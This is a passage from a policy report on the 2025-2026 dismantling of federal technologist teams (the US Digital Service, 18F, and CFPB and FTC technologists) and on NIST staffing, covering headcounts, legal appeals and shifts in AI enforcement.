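Both groups have appealed to the Federal Circuit. In Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), their lawyers argue that Congress has long used "reduction in force" to mean any action to cut headcount, and that an agency cannot avoid review by ignoring the rules. The acting special counsel, a Trump appointee whose office investigates complaints from federal employees, had argued in an earlier case before the board that the mass firings were not disguised layoffs. He also argued that agencies that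 had not carried out such firings were failing to use probation to screen out unsuitable staff. Rosenthal and Schwartz expect the Federal Circuit to hear arguments in 2027.

If the government wins in both the Ninth and Federal Circuits, most of the fired employees will have nowhere to challenge the February firings as a whole.

### What happened to the AI hires

Alsup's total of 25,406 has no breakdown by occupation, so it does not show how many surge recruits agencies fired. Hiring dates and types of appointment give some idea of how many were at risk.

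The government had hired about 172 people for AI roles by the end of March 2024 and more than 200 by the middle of the year. The roughly 30 who joined in between were still in their first year in February 2025, whatever their type of appointment. Any of the 52 US Digital Corps fellows who started on schedule were also in their first year, and the White House may have included some of them in its total. Among the earlier 172, excepted-service recruits were still in their trial periods, but those who had joined the competitive service before mid-February 2024 had generally finished probation.

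Most probationary employees kept their jobs. Agencies fired the equivalent of 7 percent of the roughly 374,000 employees with less than two years' service, who made up 16.2 percent of the workforce before the cuts. At that rate, agencies would have fired about 14 of the 200 AI recruits. The true number could be much higher or lower because firings varied widely by agency. The Justice Department fired none of its probationary employees, while the Interior Department fired about 1,700.

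It is unclear from Homeland Security's firing totals whether its AI Corps lost anyone. The department fired 313 probationary employees by Doubleday's count, or about 369 according to Cohen Milstein, which is less than 0.2 percent of its more than 200,000 employees. The AI Corps may therefore have lost no one. But because only 50 members were planned, it could also have lost all of them without changing the department's total much.

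These recruits could also leave by accepting deferred resignation, and some had appointments that were due to end anyway. A Presidential Innovation Fellow who started before April 2024 would have finished by the end of March 2025 unless GSA extended the fellowship. Digital Corps fellows who started in summer 2024 were due to move into permanent jobs in summer 2026, when agencies were still hiring about a quarter fewer people than usual.

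Agencies already had too few AI specialists, so even a small loss would have hurt. In April 2024 they reported needing over 350 more than they planned to hire. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists limited workforce capacity among the obstacles to using AI. It draws on data up to 2025 and interviews with technologists from eight agencies.

The class appeals may eventually produce a better count of the AI specialists who were fired. Agencies have to identify the members of each class to notify them, and those lists could be matched to job titles.

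## Case histories of the US Digital Service and 18F

In early 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the DOGE Service, and GSA closed 18F. These had been the government's two central software teams. OPM's data contain little information about either team, so the best evidence comes from former employees, official emails, legal filings and a GAO audit.

### How the two teams worked

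The US Digital Service and 18F both date from 2014. The Digital Service belonged to the White House budget office, and its first administrator, Mikey Dickerson, left a job at Google to run it. It recruited engineers, designers and product managers, mostly from private companies, for tours that typically lasted two years (Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*). The recruits worked in small teams inside agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, often for much less than they had earned before.

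18F grew out of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists who join the government for a year. Many wanted to stay, so GSA gave them a team to join. By 2025, 18F had about 90 employees, all in senior pay grades, across Washington and more than a dozen states. They included procurement specialists and account managers as well as engineers and designers.

*Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) compares the Digital Service to the Marine Corps and 18F, which Hartley co-founded, to the Peace Corps. The Digital Service had White House backing and sometimes went into an agency uninvited, usually to rescue a failing project. In its early years it favored engineers. 18F worked only where an agency had asked for help, tended to join projects earlier, and put more weight on design. The two teams occasionally clashed, but Eaves and Hartley think the government was better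 off with both.

The two were also funded differently. Congress funded the Digital Service through a yearly appropriation, while 18F employed its staff with a long-term loan from GSA's Acquisition Services Fund, which it repaid by billing other agencies for staff time. By February 2025 it charged $250 an hour, according to 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), a legal filing by former employees. Agencies could decline to hire 18F, so it had to show that its work was worth the money. But it also had to keep finding paying clients, and Eaves and Hartley concede that this sometimes kept it away from the government's most critical needs.

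### What they built and what auditors found

Both teams worked on Direct File, the IRS website that let people file their federal taxes for free. In Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service*, a source said that the initial team came entirely from the Digital Service. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* reports that 18F helped the IRS build the site. The IRS offered it in 12 states in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

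The Digital Service also built a State Department tool for tracking passport renewals and a site that helped people find COVID-19 vaccines. It deliberately let agencies take the credit. Some of its staff later regretted this, because when the service came under attack, few people outside government knew what it had done.

18F had completed 455 projects by its tenth anniversary in March 2024, including a redesign of ada.gov, the Justice Department's website on disability rights law. Its most widely used products addressed problems that its staff met in one project after another. For example, Eaves and Hartley estimate that federal rules on security, privacy and accessibility could raise the cost of even a single-page website to between $3 million and $5 million. 18F therefore built Federalist, a publishing platform that already met the rules, so that each new site did not have to be built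 from scratch.

Once such a product had proved useful, 18F handed it to its parent organization, GSA's Technology Transformation Services (TTS), to run for the whole government. These products included Cloud.gov, which hosts agencies' software and later absorbed Federalist; Login.gov, which the public uses to sign in to federal websites; and a shared design system. Eaves and Hartley say that another 18F tool, which lets officials compare contract prices, has saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but they do not show how they calculated this.

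GSA's inspector general found in several early audits that 18F had failed to follow federal regulations and GSA's own procedures. 18F was also costing GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 the inspector general reported that agencies had received false assurances about Login.gov, which had never met the federal standard for verifying a user's identity. Federal News Network blames 18F for this, but TTS, 18F's parent organization, took over Login.gov and may be at fault instead. GSA tried to fix 18F after each critical audit, and the team won back some of its customers' trust in about its last four years.

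### The conversion of the Digital Service

Trump's order of January 20, 2025, renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and moved it out of the budget office, making it a separate part of the Executive Office of the President. He also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within it to pursue an 18-month agenda and close on July 4, 2026. The service itself had no end date. DOGE teams in the agencies, each typically with a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer, were to coordinate with the service. Agency heads had to give the service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and IT systems. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Trump had not specified whether the Digital Service's existing projects would continue or whether its staff would keep their jobs.

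The move also made the service less open. In March 2025 its officials refused a Freedom of Information Act request, arguing that the act no longer applied to them because their administrator now reported to the president's chief of staff. But one federal judge ordered the DOGE Service to comply with such requests.

Some employees were cautiously optimistic at first. DOGE wanted to bring in technologists from the private sector, as the Digital Service had done for a decade, and these employees thought DOGE could use people who already knew where the agencies' systems needed work. That evening they received an email from an unfamiliar address telling them to book 15-minute interviews for the next day.

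The interviewers generally would not give their last names. They asked staff what made them exceptional and which colleagues were not worth keeping. One employee asked her interviewer whether he had a security clearance, and he replied that it was a "one-way interview." At a meeting the following week, staff heard that the agency they had joined no longer existed. A DOGE human resources representative encouraged them to take deferred resignation.

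Ted Carstensen, who had been running the service, left on February 6, and staff did not know who had replaced him. The White House named Amy Gleason, a former Digital Service adviser, as acting administrator on February 25. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a DOGE Service official swore that she had held the post since February 18. Employees told Scripps News that she had attended meetings without mentioning the role. Before then, Steve Davis, a close aide to Musk, had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organization. Vought later testified that Davis had led the service.

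On February 14, dozens of U.S. DOGE Service employees received an unsigned email saying that the service "no longer has a need for your services" because of its restructuring and new mission. Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* reports that one of them publicly estimated that about 50 people had lost their jobs, while another knew of 29. White House spokesman Harrison Fields told the outlet that Trump had a mandate to root out waste and that this was hard in a system full of "bureaucracy and bloat." Jennifer Pahlka, who helped create the Digital Service, responded that the administration had just fired some of the people best able to make government efficient.

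Starting on February 16, DOGE tried to draw the remaining staff into its own work. Twenty-one of them resigned together on February 25. In a letter to the White House chief of staff, they wrote that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems, jeopardize Americans' sensitive data, or dismantle critical public services." They accused DOGE of firing technical experts, mishandling sensitive data and breaking critical systems. According to CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*, DOGE official Katie Miller replied on X, "These were full remote workers who hung Trans flags from their workplaces."

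The letter, the seven current and former employees who spoke to Scripps News, and the people Goldman interviewed all describe these weeks in similar terms. Most of these people stayed anonymous, so some may have contributed to more than one account. They are credible witnesses to what the interviewers asked and refused to answer, but less so to why DOGE fired particular colleagues. Several thought the interviews tested political loyalty, but they did not see how DOGE used the answers. Confirming the accusation about broken systems would require evidence from the systems themselves.

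### How many people left the Digital Service

Published headcounts for early 2025 are not fully consistent. Engadget's *DOGE workers quit rather than help Musk "dismantle critical public services"* reports that DOGE fired about 40 of the original staff and absorbed the remaining 65, 21 of whom then resigned.

| Date | Original staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 220 | Congressional Research Service |
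| Late 2024 | More than 200 | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 20, 2025 | More than 160 | Scripps News |
| February, after the dismissals | 65 | Engadget |
| March 14, 2025 | 79 | Scripps News |

The figure of 65 staff after the dismissals but before the resignations doesn't fit the other counts. It implies a staff of only about 105 before the dismissals and 44 after the resignations, but 79 were still there in mid-March. A starting staff of 160 fits better. Subtracting 40 to 50 dismissals and 21 resignations leaves about 90 to 100 people, and another 10 to 20 could have quit individually or taken deferred resignation by March 14. The 65 may have been only those whom DOGE had drawn into its own work. The earlier fall, from over 200 to about 160, probably includes people whose tours had ended and others who left with the Biden administration.

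By mid-March, the US Digital Service had lost about half of the staff it had on inauguration day, and the losses continued. GAO found 127 people who had worked there as "digital services" experts or consultants at some point after January 20, 2025, in fields such as design and engineering. Only 20 of them were still in their posts on January 16, 2026, which means 84 percent had left. Because tours last two years, about half would have been expected to leave within a year anyway. GAO does not say how many of the 127 had joined before Trump took office, so the 20 may include newer recruits.

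White House officials answered some of GAO's questions but did not provide the personnel records it requested or agree to interviews. Of the 25 agencies GAO asked for information, 10 had not supplied it by late July 2026.

### The DOGE Service after Musk

Musk and Davis left in May 2025. In November, Kupor told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity. Fortune (2025) reports that he then said on X that DOGE might no longer have central leadership under the DOGE Service but that its principles were "alive and well." GAO identified 206 people who had worked on DOGE's agenda from within the White House. At least 128 had left those positions by the end of January 2026. A few of the others had taken on different work, such as advising the National Design Studio, a newer White House team.

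By the following summer, Gleason had a new job running a health technology office at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that Vought told Congress he had no plans for a closing report on DOGE. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, far short of Musk's original goal of $2 trillion.

The temporary organization ended on schedule on July 4, 2026. DOGE announced that its formal mission was over but that the effort to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse would continue (Fox Business, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, 2026). Two weeks later, nearly two dozen people DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

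Trump's order did not abolish the DOGE Service itself. GAO noted in August that the service could keep working on DOGE's initiatives, and the White House had asked Congress for $35 million to fund it in the coming fiscal year. The service had also moved away from cost-cutting and back toward services for the public, according to People Matters, a trade publication that drew partly on Reuters. If that continues, the service will be doing something like its original job with far fewer experienced staff.

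### The closure of 18F

18F's last weeks began similarly. On January 24, 2025, the administration put Thomas Shedd, who had worked at Tesla for eight years, in charge of TTS. Five days later, he required some 18F staff to attend one-on-one meetings with people from DOGE, most of whom would not give their full names. Some invitations came from private email addresses.

On January 31, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, ran an article calling 18F one of the most "defiantly left-wing units" in government, with names and pictures of some of its staff. Early the next day Musk shared the article on X with the word "Deleted." He also shared another account's post that called 18F a "far left government computer office" and mentioned its work on Direct File, and he again wrote that the group had been deleted, although it lasted another month.

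In February, 18F employees objected when Shedd and DOGE staff sought administrator access to TTS systems. They argued that neither had completed the vetting that security rules required or given a business reason. Late that month, GSA moved 16 of the employees to other jobs in the agency.

Shedd sent his final email at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, March 1. He wrote that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical" and that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both the administration and GSA. Staff apparently lost access to their government email immediately and phoned each other that night to find out what had happened, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*.

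Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reports that about 85 people lost their jobs. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* cites two of them, who put the number at about 90. The true number could be closer to 74 if 18F's usual staff of 90 included the 16 people GSA had already moved.

18F's employees were formally laid off with 60 days' notice, unlike the Digital Service employees dismissed in February. But length of service gave them no protection, because GSA had limited the competitive area to 18F. When they asked for the rankings, GSA's layoff team replied in April that it had used "liquidation provisions," which disregard employees' standing. None of them could bump or retreat into another job at GSA.

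Many of these people probably do not appear in the count of technical specialists who left. GSA laid off only 46 IT and telecommunications staff in all of 2025, about half the number who lost their jobs at 18F. Designers, account managers and procurement specialists generally belong to other job series.

### Was 18F worth keeping?

GSA had reasons to look for savings. Its leaders had told offices to plan for a 50 percent cut in spending, and its acting head, Stephen Ehikian, was counting on AI to reduce headcount. No law required GSA to run a software consultancy, and 18F had a history of losing money. In his email, Shedd cited Trump's February order on layoffs and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting."

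GSA had defined non-essential consulting as contracts that merely produce "a report, research, coaching or an artifact." That definition only partly fits 18F, which wrote guides and trained federal employees but also built working software. GSA meant the definition for contracts with outside firms, and agencies may need more of those contracts now that they cannot hire 18F.

The savings were probably small too. Closing 18F saved GSA the team's salaries but also ended the fees it brought in. The former employees say demand far exceeded what they could take on, with tens of millions of dollars' worth of work waiting for staff. They say the work "mostly" paid for itself, which suggests that 18F still lost some money. GSA gave no figures when it closed the team, so the size of any loss in its last years is unclear. About a month later, according to the former employees, the part of GSA that oversaw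 18F advertised jobs much like theirs.

Eaves and Hartley ask why the government did not reform 18F instead of closing it. They admit that some of its projects failed and that Login.gov had mixed results, but argue that a team trying new approaches will have failures. They also say that contractors lobbied against 18F. Their case is strongest on procurement. Agencies will always buy most of their software, and they need people who can tell whether a bid is sensible. Being able to build software in-house also gives them some leverage over vendors. 18F was not the only possible source of advice on bids, but GSA closed it without naming a replacement.

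### The appeal

On May 28, 2025, five former leaders of 18F appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board on behalf of about 80 colleagues, seeking reinstatement with back pay. According to FedScoop, the class covers permanent and term employees with more than a year's service. This may be why it is smaller than the number of people who lost their jobs.

The laid-off employees argue that GSA had no valid reason for the layoff and drew the competitive area too narrowly. They also say the administration singled them out because of their perceived politics, their support for diversity programs and their objections to DOGE's access to sensitive systems. They add that 11 of the 16 people GSA moved to other jobs before the layoff were white men.

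Much of this account rests on public posts and official emails rather than memory. Musk's post of February 1 is the best evidence that politics played a part. He wrote it ten days before Trump's order on layoffs, in response to a complaint about 18F's politics rather than its costs. The argument over administrator access began on February 10, so it cannot explain the post, though it could have influenced the decision to close 18F. Staff had already protested in January, when GSA shut down a discussion group on diversity.

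Some of these facts also have an innocent explanation. By January 31, GSA was already planning to halve its spending. 18F was a consultancy in an organization that otherwise mostly ran products, so it was an obvious target for a campaign against consulting. Shedd's reference to "top levels of leadership" is consistent with an instruction from Musk but does not name him. The former employees were not present when their leaders made the decision, and their filing is one side's account.

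However, they may not need to prove a motive, because in layoff appeals the agency has to show that it probably had a legitimate organizational reason and that it followed the rules. The board has also held since 1980 that an agency may not use a reorganization with no substance as a pretext for removing particular people. The job advertisements could matter. In 1984 the board rejected an agency's claim of a shortage of work partly because the agency was creating positions in the same division.

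The appeal was still pending on March 1, 2026, according to a statement on the former employees' website, 18F (2026). OPM's takeover of layoff appeals should not affect 18F, because it covers only notices from September 2026 onward. The Merit Systems Protection Board also noted in another case that OPM's original proposal was not retroactive.

The Digital Service's former staff have fewer grounds for appeal. Class appeals by probationary employees cover the service, but the 21 staff who left on February 25 resigned, so they have no layoff to challenge.

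### Lost expertise and unfinished projects

Converting the US Digital Service into the DOGE Service removed a similar share of staff to abolishing 18F. In January 2026 the DOGE Service still had 20 digital services experts and consultants, 16 percent of the 127 counted by GAO. GSA moved 16 people out of 18F before closing it, between 15 and 18 percent of the team, depending on whether the figure of 90 for 18F included them. The DOGE Service kept its budget and its place in the White House, so a later administration could rebuild it more easily than 18F. Former employees of both teams doubt that experienced technologists would trust the government enough to come back.

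The Digital Service mainly lost people who had learned how particular agencies' systems worked. Itir Cole, who resigned in February, had spent a year and a half on the software that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track diseases from anthrax to Zika. Naveen Eluthesen, one of the 21, had worked on systems that helped people keep their health insurance and food stamps. Anne Marshall, the director of data science and engineering, had worked at Amazon for 13 years. Engineers with similar skills would need time to learn the agencies' rules, their data and whom to ask.

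Most of the service's completed products belong to the agencies that run them, so its conversion did not shut them down, but it did damage unfinished work. The employees whom DOGE fired had worked on projects including disease tracking, child tax credit payments and veterans' access to health care, according to Scripps News. Cole said that productivity was at a standstill, though she was relying partly on accounts from people still in government. A man who had been at the service since 2020 told Goldman that DOGE had fired the rest of his team, and that he was finishing their project alone and planned to resign as soon as it was done.

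When 18F closed, agencies lost access to a combination of skills they rarely have in one place. Its procurement specialists helped agencies write contracts and choose vendors. Its designers did user research, observing and interviewing the people who would use a service before and while engineers built it. An agency that skips this research may learn only after launch that applicants cannot complete a form. The effects of losing these skills are hard to measure because they appear later, as overpriced contracts or confusing websites, and nobody can be sure that 18F would have prevented them.

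Several 18F projects stopped partway when GSA closed the office. Its public code repository showed ongoing work on weather.gov and for the Justice Department at the time. On their website (18F, 2025), former employees also listed projects to speed up federal permits and make tax filing easier, which they said agencies had already funded. The affected agencies could hire a contractor, finish the work with their own staff or drop it.

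Some of 18F's work survives. Its guides and much of its code were public, and many of its former staff now work for state and local governments, nonprofits and startups. TTS kept the products 18F had handed over, including Login.gov and Cloud.gov.

But TTS was shrinking as well. In March 2025 Shedd told its staff that he would halve the workforce and limit its work to what the law required, what GSA considered critical, and the administration's priorities. An inspector general later found that staffing had fallen by 67 percent since January 25, according to *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*. TTS had already lost these employees by the time GSA dropped its plans for further layoffs there, after a federal judge ordered a pause.

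## Case histories of technologist teams at consumer protection and enforcement agencies

While the Digital Service and 18F built software for the government, a smaller group of federal technologists examined companies' software to help determine whether the companies were breaking the law. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fired nearly all of its technologists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost some staff from its Office of Technology but kept the office. Both agencies also changed their enforcement priorities, which probably explains most of the change in their AI work.

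### What technologists do in an investigation

Lawyers run enforcement cases, and technologists advise them on the evidence. The FTC staffed its Office of Technology with software and privacy engineers, data scientists, user experience researchers and investigative journalists.

Technologists' work on a case starts with the demand for data. A lawyer who asks for "all documents about the algorithm" may get thousands of slides, whereas an engineer knows to ask for the training data, the code's change history, the company's own test results, and the logs. Engineers need the logs because code shows only what a system should do, not what it did to particular customers. User experience researchers study the screens customers see. In its complaint against Uber, for example, the FTC alleged that canceling a subscription could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions.

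Technologists also test companies' claims about their products. When the FTC announced the office, Stephanie Nguyen, then the agency's chief technology officer, said this could mean checking whether an AI product was "oozing with snake oil" (The Washington Times, 2023).

Finally, technologists help design remedies. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, it still has the model after deleting the data, and the model may be more valuable. The FTC has therefore ordered several companies, including Amazon, Ring and WeightWatchers, to delete models or algorithms as well. Someone has to work out which models used the data and whether the company has deleted them.

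The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows where these skills matter. Workado advertised the tool as nearly 99 percent accurate and said it had developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the complaint alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively and that the tool was no more accurate than a coin flip.

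To check a detector's accuracy on ordinary text, an investigator has to find out what the model was trained on, collect ordinary text whose authorship is known, run it through the detector and count the errors. A lawyer who saw only a test on academic papers might have found the 99 percent figure convincing. The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about such products without reliable evidence. The FTC announced the order in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, so much of the investigation probably took place under Biden.

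### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The CFPB, which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis, began hiring technologists in 2022. By early 2025 it had about 20 among its 1,700 staff. They looked into banks' customer service chatbots, confusing interfaces, and whether lenders properly explained decisions made with AI, such as mortgage approvals. Their chief, Erie Meyer, had previously been the top technologist at the FTC.

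The bureau's work stopped before the technologists lost their jobs. At the start of February, Trump fired the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, and put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge. Bessent told staff to halt investigations, new enforcement actions, rules and research papers, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Vought, the White House budget director, took over within days. On February 10 he told employees not to "perform any work tasks", according to the Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Consumer Financial Protection Bureau CFPB* (2026). He had also declined the bureau's next quarterly payment from the Federal Reserve, which funds it.

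The first dismissals came the next evening. Michigan Public's *Dozens of CFPB workers are fired as the agency remains shuttered* (2025) reports that the staff union counted about 73 dismissed probationary employees. Several were enforcement lawyers with active cases. Their dismissal letters, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Fires 70 Enforcement Lawyers, Other Probationary Employees* (2025), said their "ability, knowledge and skills" did not fit the agency's current needs.

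Most of the technologists lost their jobs two days later, on February 13. That evening more than 100 employees received an email headed "Termination of Temporary/Excepted Appointment", which cited Trump's February order on cutting the workforce (American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* (2025)). Reuters saw two of the letters, both to people who had been at the bureau for more than a year and so had passed the trial period for their kind of appointment (Business Standard (2025)). The technologists were probably dismissed because of their contract type rather than any review of their work. Agencies often hire technologists on fixed terms, which lets them recruit quickly but can make it easier to dismiss a whole team at once.

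Meyer had resigned on February 7. She told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the bureau had fired all or nearly all of her team. Nobody could give an exact number because the staff no longer had access to their work accounts.

The National Treasury Employees Union and others sued, and on February 14 the administration agreed to temporarily stop firing people. In late March a federal judge ordered the bureau to reinstate the probationary and fixed-term staff it had dismissed. It is unclear how many technologists went back.

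In April the bureau tried to lay off most of its employees. The head of its 57-person research office testified that all but three senior employees there had lost their jobs. Fortune also describes a sworn statement from a member of the layoff team, who used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation. The team member said Gavin Kliger of DOGE had kept the team working for 36 hours straight to send the notices, and that a senior official had dismissed objections because "all that mattered was the numbers." Kliger did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The judge suspended the layoffs the next day, and the government appealed. Vought had meanwhile cut more than $100 million in vendor contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Workers Receive Layoff Notices in New Bid to Shutter Agency*.

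The bureau did not answer Context's questions about the technologists. The White House had called the bureau a "woke, weaponised arm of the bureaucracy", and some financial companies had long accused it of overreach. Meyer worried that nobody would be left to ask what happens when an elderly customer who needs urgent help "gets stuck in a doom loop with a robot". A fired colleague, who asked not to be named, said that without people who understand the technology, any harm could be worse and come to light too late. These predictions come from people who had just lost their jobs or their team, but who also knew the work best.

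### The FTC's Office of Technology

The FTC employed only nine technologists when Meyer left for the CFPB, and it struggled to recruit more, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. In 2023 it created the Office of Technology and planned to roughly double its technologist staff by hiring about 12 people (Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*). If it succeeded, it had between 20 and 25 technologists.

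On February 28, 2025, the FTC dismissed around a dozen people from four units, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). Since the other three units each lost at least one person, the Office of Technology lost between one and about nine people that day. The number who resigned is unknown.

The office has also changed leaders twice. In February 2025, Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced Nguyen, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). By December, Ian Mason was acting head, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025). The office still existed in April 2026, when the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* listed it among the offices that support the agency's investigators.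 The budget summary divides staff between consumer protection and competition rather than by office, so it doesn't show how many technologists remain.

The FTC as a whole shrank by less than the cuts threatened at the CFPB. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House panel in 2025 that 94 employees had left so far that year and 1,221 remained. He argued that 1,100 would be enough, because the agency had "shifted our priority, especially away from rulemaking", and that his predecessor, Lina Khan, had hired more people than it could afford (Godoy, for Reuters). The FTC's staffing history offers some support for this. The agency had the equivalent of 1,225 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, down from 1,292 the year before but more than in any year from 2019 to 2023. The 2025 figure is an average over a year that began before the cuts, so it understates the fall.

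Ferguson's agency also recognized that it needed technical capacity. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* proposed cutting staff to 1,100, but the agency requested $3.2 million to store and analyze large datasets because it expected more and more cases to depend on them. It requested another $4 million for 19 people to enforce the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A year later, the agency raised its staffing request to 1,183.

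### AI enforcement before and after January 2025

Under Biden, the FTC's best-known AI case was against Rite Aid. The agency alleged that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had caused people, including children, to be falsely accused of shoplifting, and it banned the company from using the technology. The FTC also started Operation AI Comply, a series of cases mostly about false advertising. In January 2025, it referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the risks that Snapchat's chatbot allegedly posed to young users.

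The FTC under Trump continued most of the advertising cases it inherited and opened some of its own.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Announced under | Outcome since January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Sold a "robot lawyer" that could not do what it promised | Biden | $193,000 and limits on its advertising |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | False promises about AI-powered online stores | Biden | Ban on selling business opportunities |
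| Ascend Ecom | Similar promises, costing customers at least $25 million | Biden | Same ban |
| FBA Machine | Similar promises, costing customers over $15 million | Biden | Same ban |
| Rytr | Sold a tool that could mass-produce false reviews | Biden | FTC set aside its own 2024 order |
| Workado | Exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector | Trump | Must have evidence for its claims |
| Air AI | Falsely promised businesses large profits from its AI | Trump | Same ban, and $18 million, partly suspended |
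| Cox Media Group and two others | Falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service that used "active listening" | Trump | $930,000 |

The last settlement became final in August 2026 (FTC, 2026). In nearly all of these cases, the FTC accused a company of misleading its customers about what its AI could do. In its April 2026 testimony, the agency described no AI case like Rite Aid, where the system itself allegedly harmed people who had not chosen to use it. But Rite Aid was unusual under Biden too, so the mix of cases has changed less between the two administrations than their language about AI.

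The FTC's clearest reversal was in the Rytr case. In 2024 it argued that the company gave others the means to deceive consumers. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, reasoning that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that customers would break the law, had not shown that injury was likely, and had ignored the tool's obvious benefits. The agency told Congress that it wanted to reassure the AI industry that it had "turned the page on needlessly burdening lawful innovation."

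In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they develop companion chatbots and protect children who use them. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Meador wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if further inquiries showed that companies had broken the law.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and internal documents. This consumer protection investigation is separate from the government's testing of frontier models.

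State attorneys general have also brought major AI suits in 2026, including Florida's against OpenAI. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects that suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs.

### Lost staff or changed policy?

Bessent and Vought had stopped investigations at the CFPB before the bureau fired its technologists, so the firings cannot have caused the halt. The firings matter more for the bureau's ability to resume such work. In October 2024 it had opened an investigation into Meta's use of financial data for advertising, and that December it had claimed authority to supervise Google Pay. A director who wanted to pursue such matters again would need people who could examine the companies' systems. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Context that the bureau might drop cases against favored companies "either for ideological or staffing-related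 reasons". An outsider would find it hard to tell which reason applied.

Policy also explains the reversals at the FTC better than staffing does. Ferguson had voted against the Rytr complaint as a commissioner in 2024, before the staff cuts. He promised a hands-off approach to AI governance while continuing to pursue fraud, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners, who would have been in the minority. Both had called for tougher regulation of facial recognition and AI, according to The Record.

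The FTC has also removed old guidance. Common Dreams reports that the Office of Technology helped produce one of the deleted posts, which covered AI's harms to consumers. The FTC also deleted posts supporting open-source AI, even though the administration favors it. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC spokesman, told TechCrunch that he was shocked by that deletion (*FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*).

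In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of its power over deceptive practices, warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The agency asked for public comment on the proposal (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). A shortage of technologists does not by itself explain this position.

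Staffing could still limit what the FTC achieves, because the subpoenas will require more of its remaining expertise than most of its AI cases since January 2025. Investigators need little knowledge of AI to show that a get-rich-quick scheme lied about earnings, since they can often compare its advertisements with what customers made. To judge whether OpenAI or Anthropic misled the public about safety, they may have to interpret test results and records of how a model behaved. They may also have fewer lawyers to help them, as the law firm Steptoe cites an estimate that the FTC has lost about 60 staff.

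## Staff and budget records of NIST

NIST writes the standards and test methods that agencies and companies use to check whether software is secure or an AI model is accurate. It cannot fine companies or take them to court. More than 700 people left NIST in 2025. Its staff shrank much faster than its budget because Congress rejected most of the budget cuts that the administration proposed.

### How NIST makes standards

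A standard usually begins with measurement research. For example, before anyone can set an accuracy target for deepfake detectors, researchers need a way to measure accuracy that gives the same result in different laboratories. NIST staff then draft the standard, publish it for comment, revise it and issue a final version. The standard is usually voluntary for companies but often mandatory for federal agencies.

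A standard meant to apply abroad has to get through the committees of international standards organizations, where experts from companies and governments negotiate the wording, sometimes for years. More than 400 of NIST's technical staff sit on over 1,600 committees, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST also runs US groups that work out the American position before an international committee decides.

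NIST has so few people for so many committees that it probably has only one representative on many of them. When that person leaves, a successor has to learn the technical subject, the history of the draft and why earlier proposals failed. Until then, the committee continues without NIST. A research project may also stop if the only person who understood it leaves.

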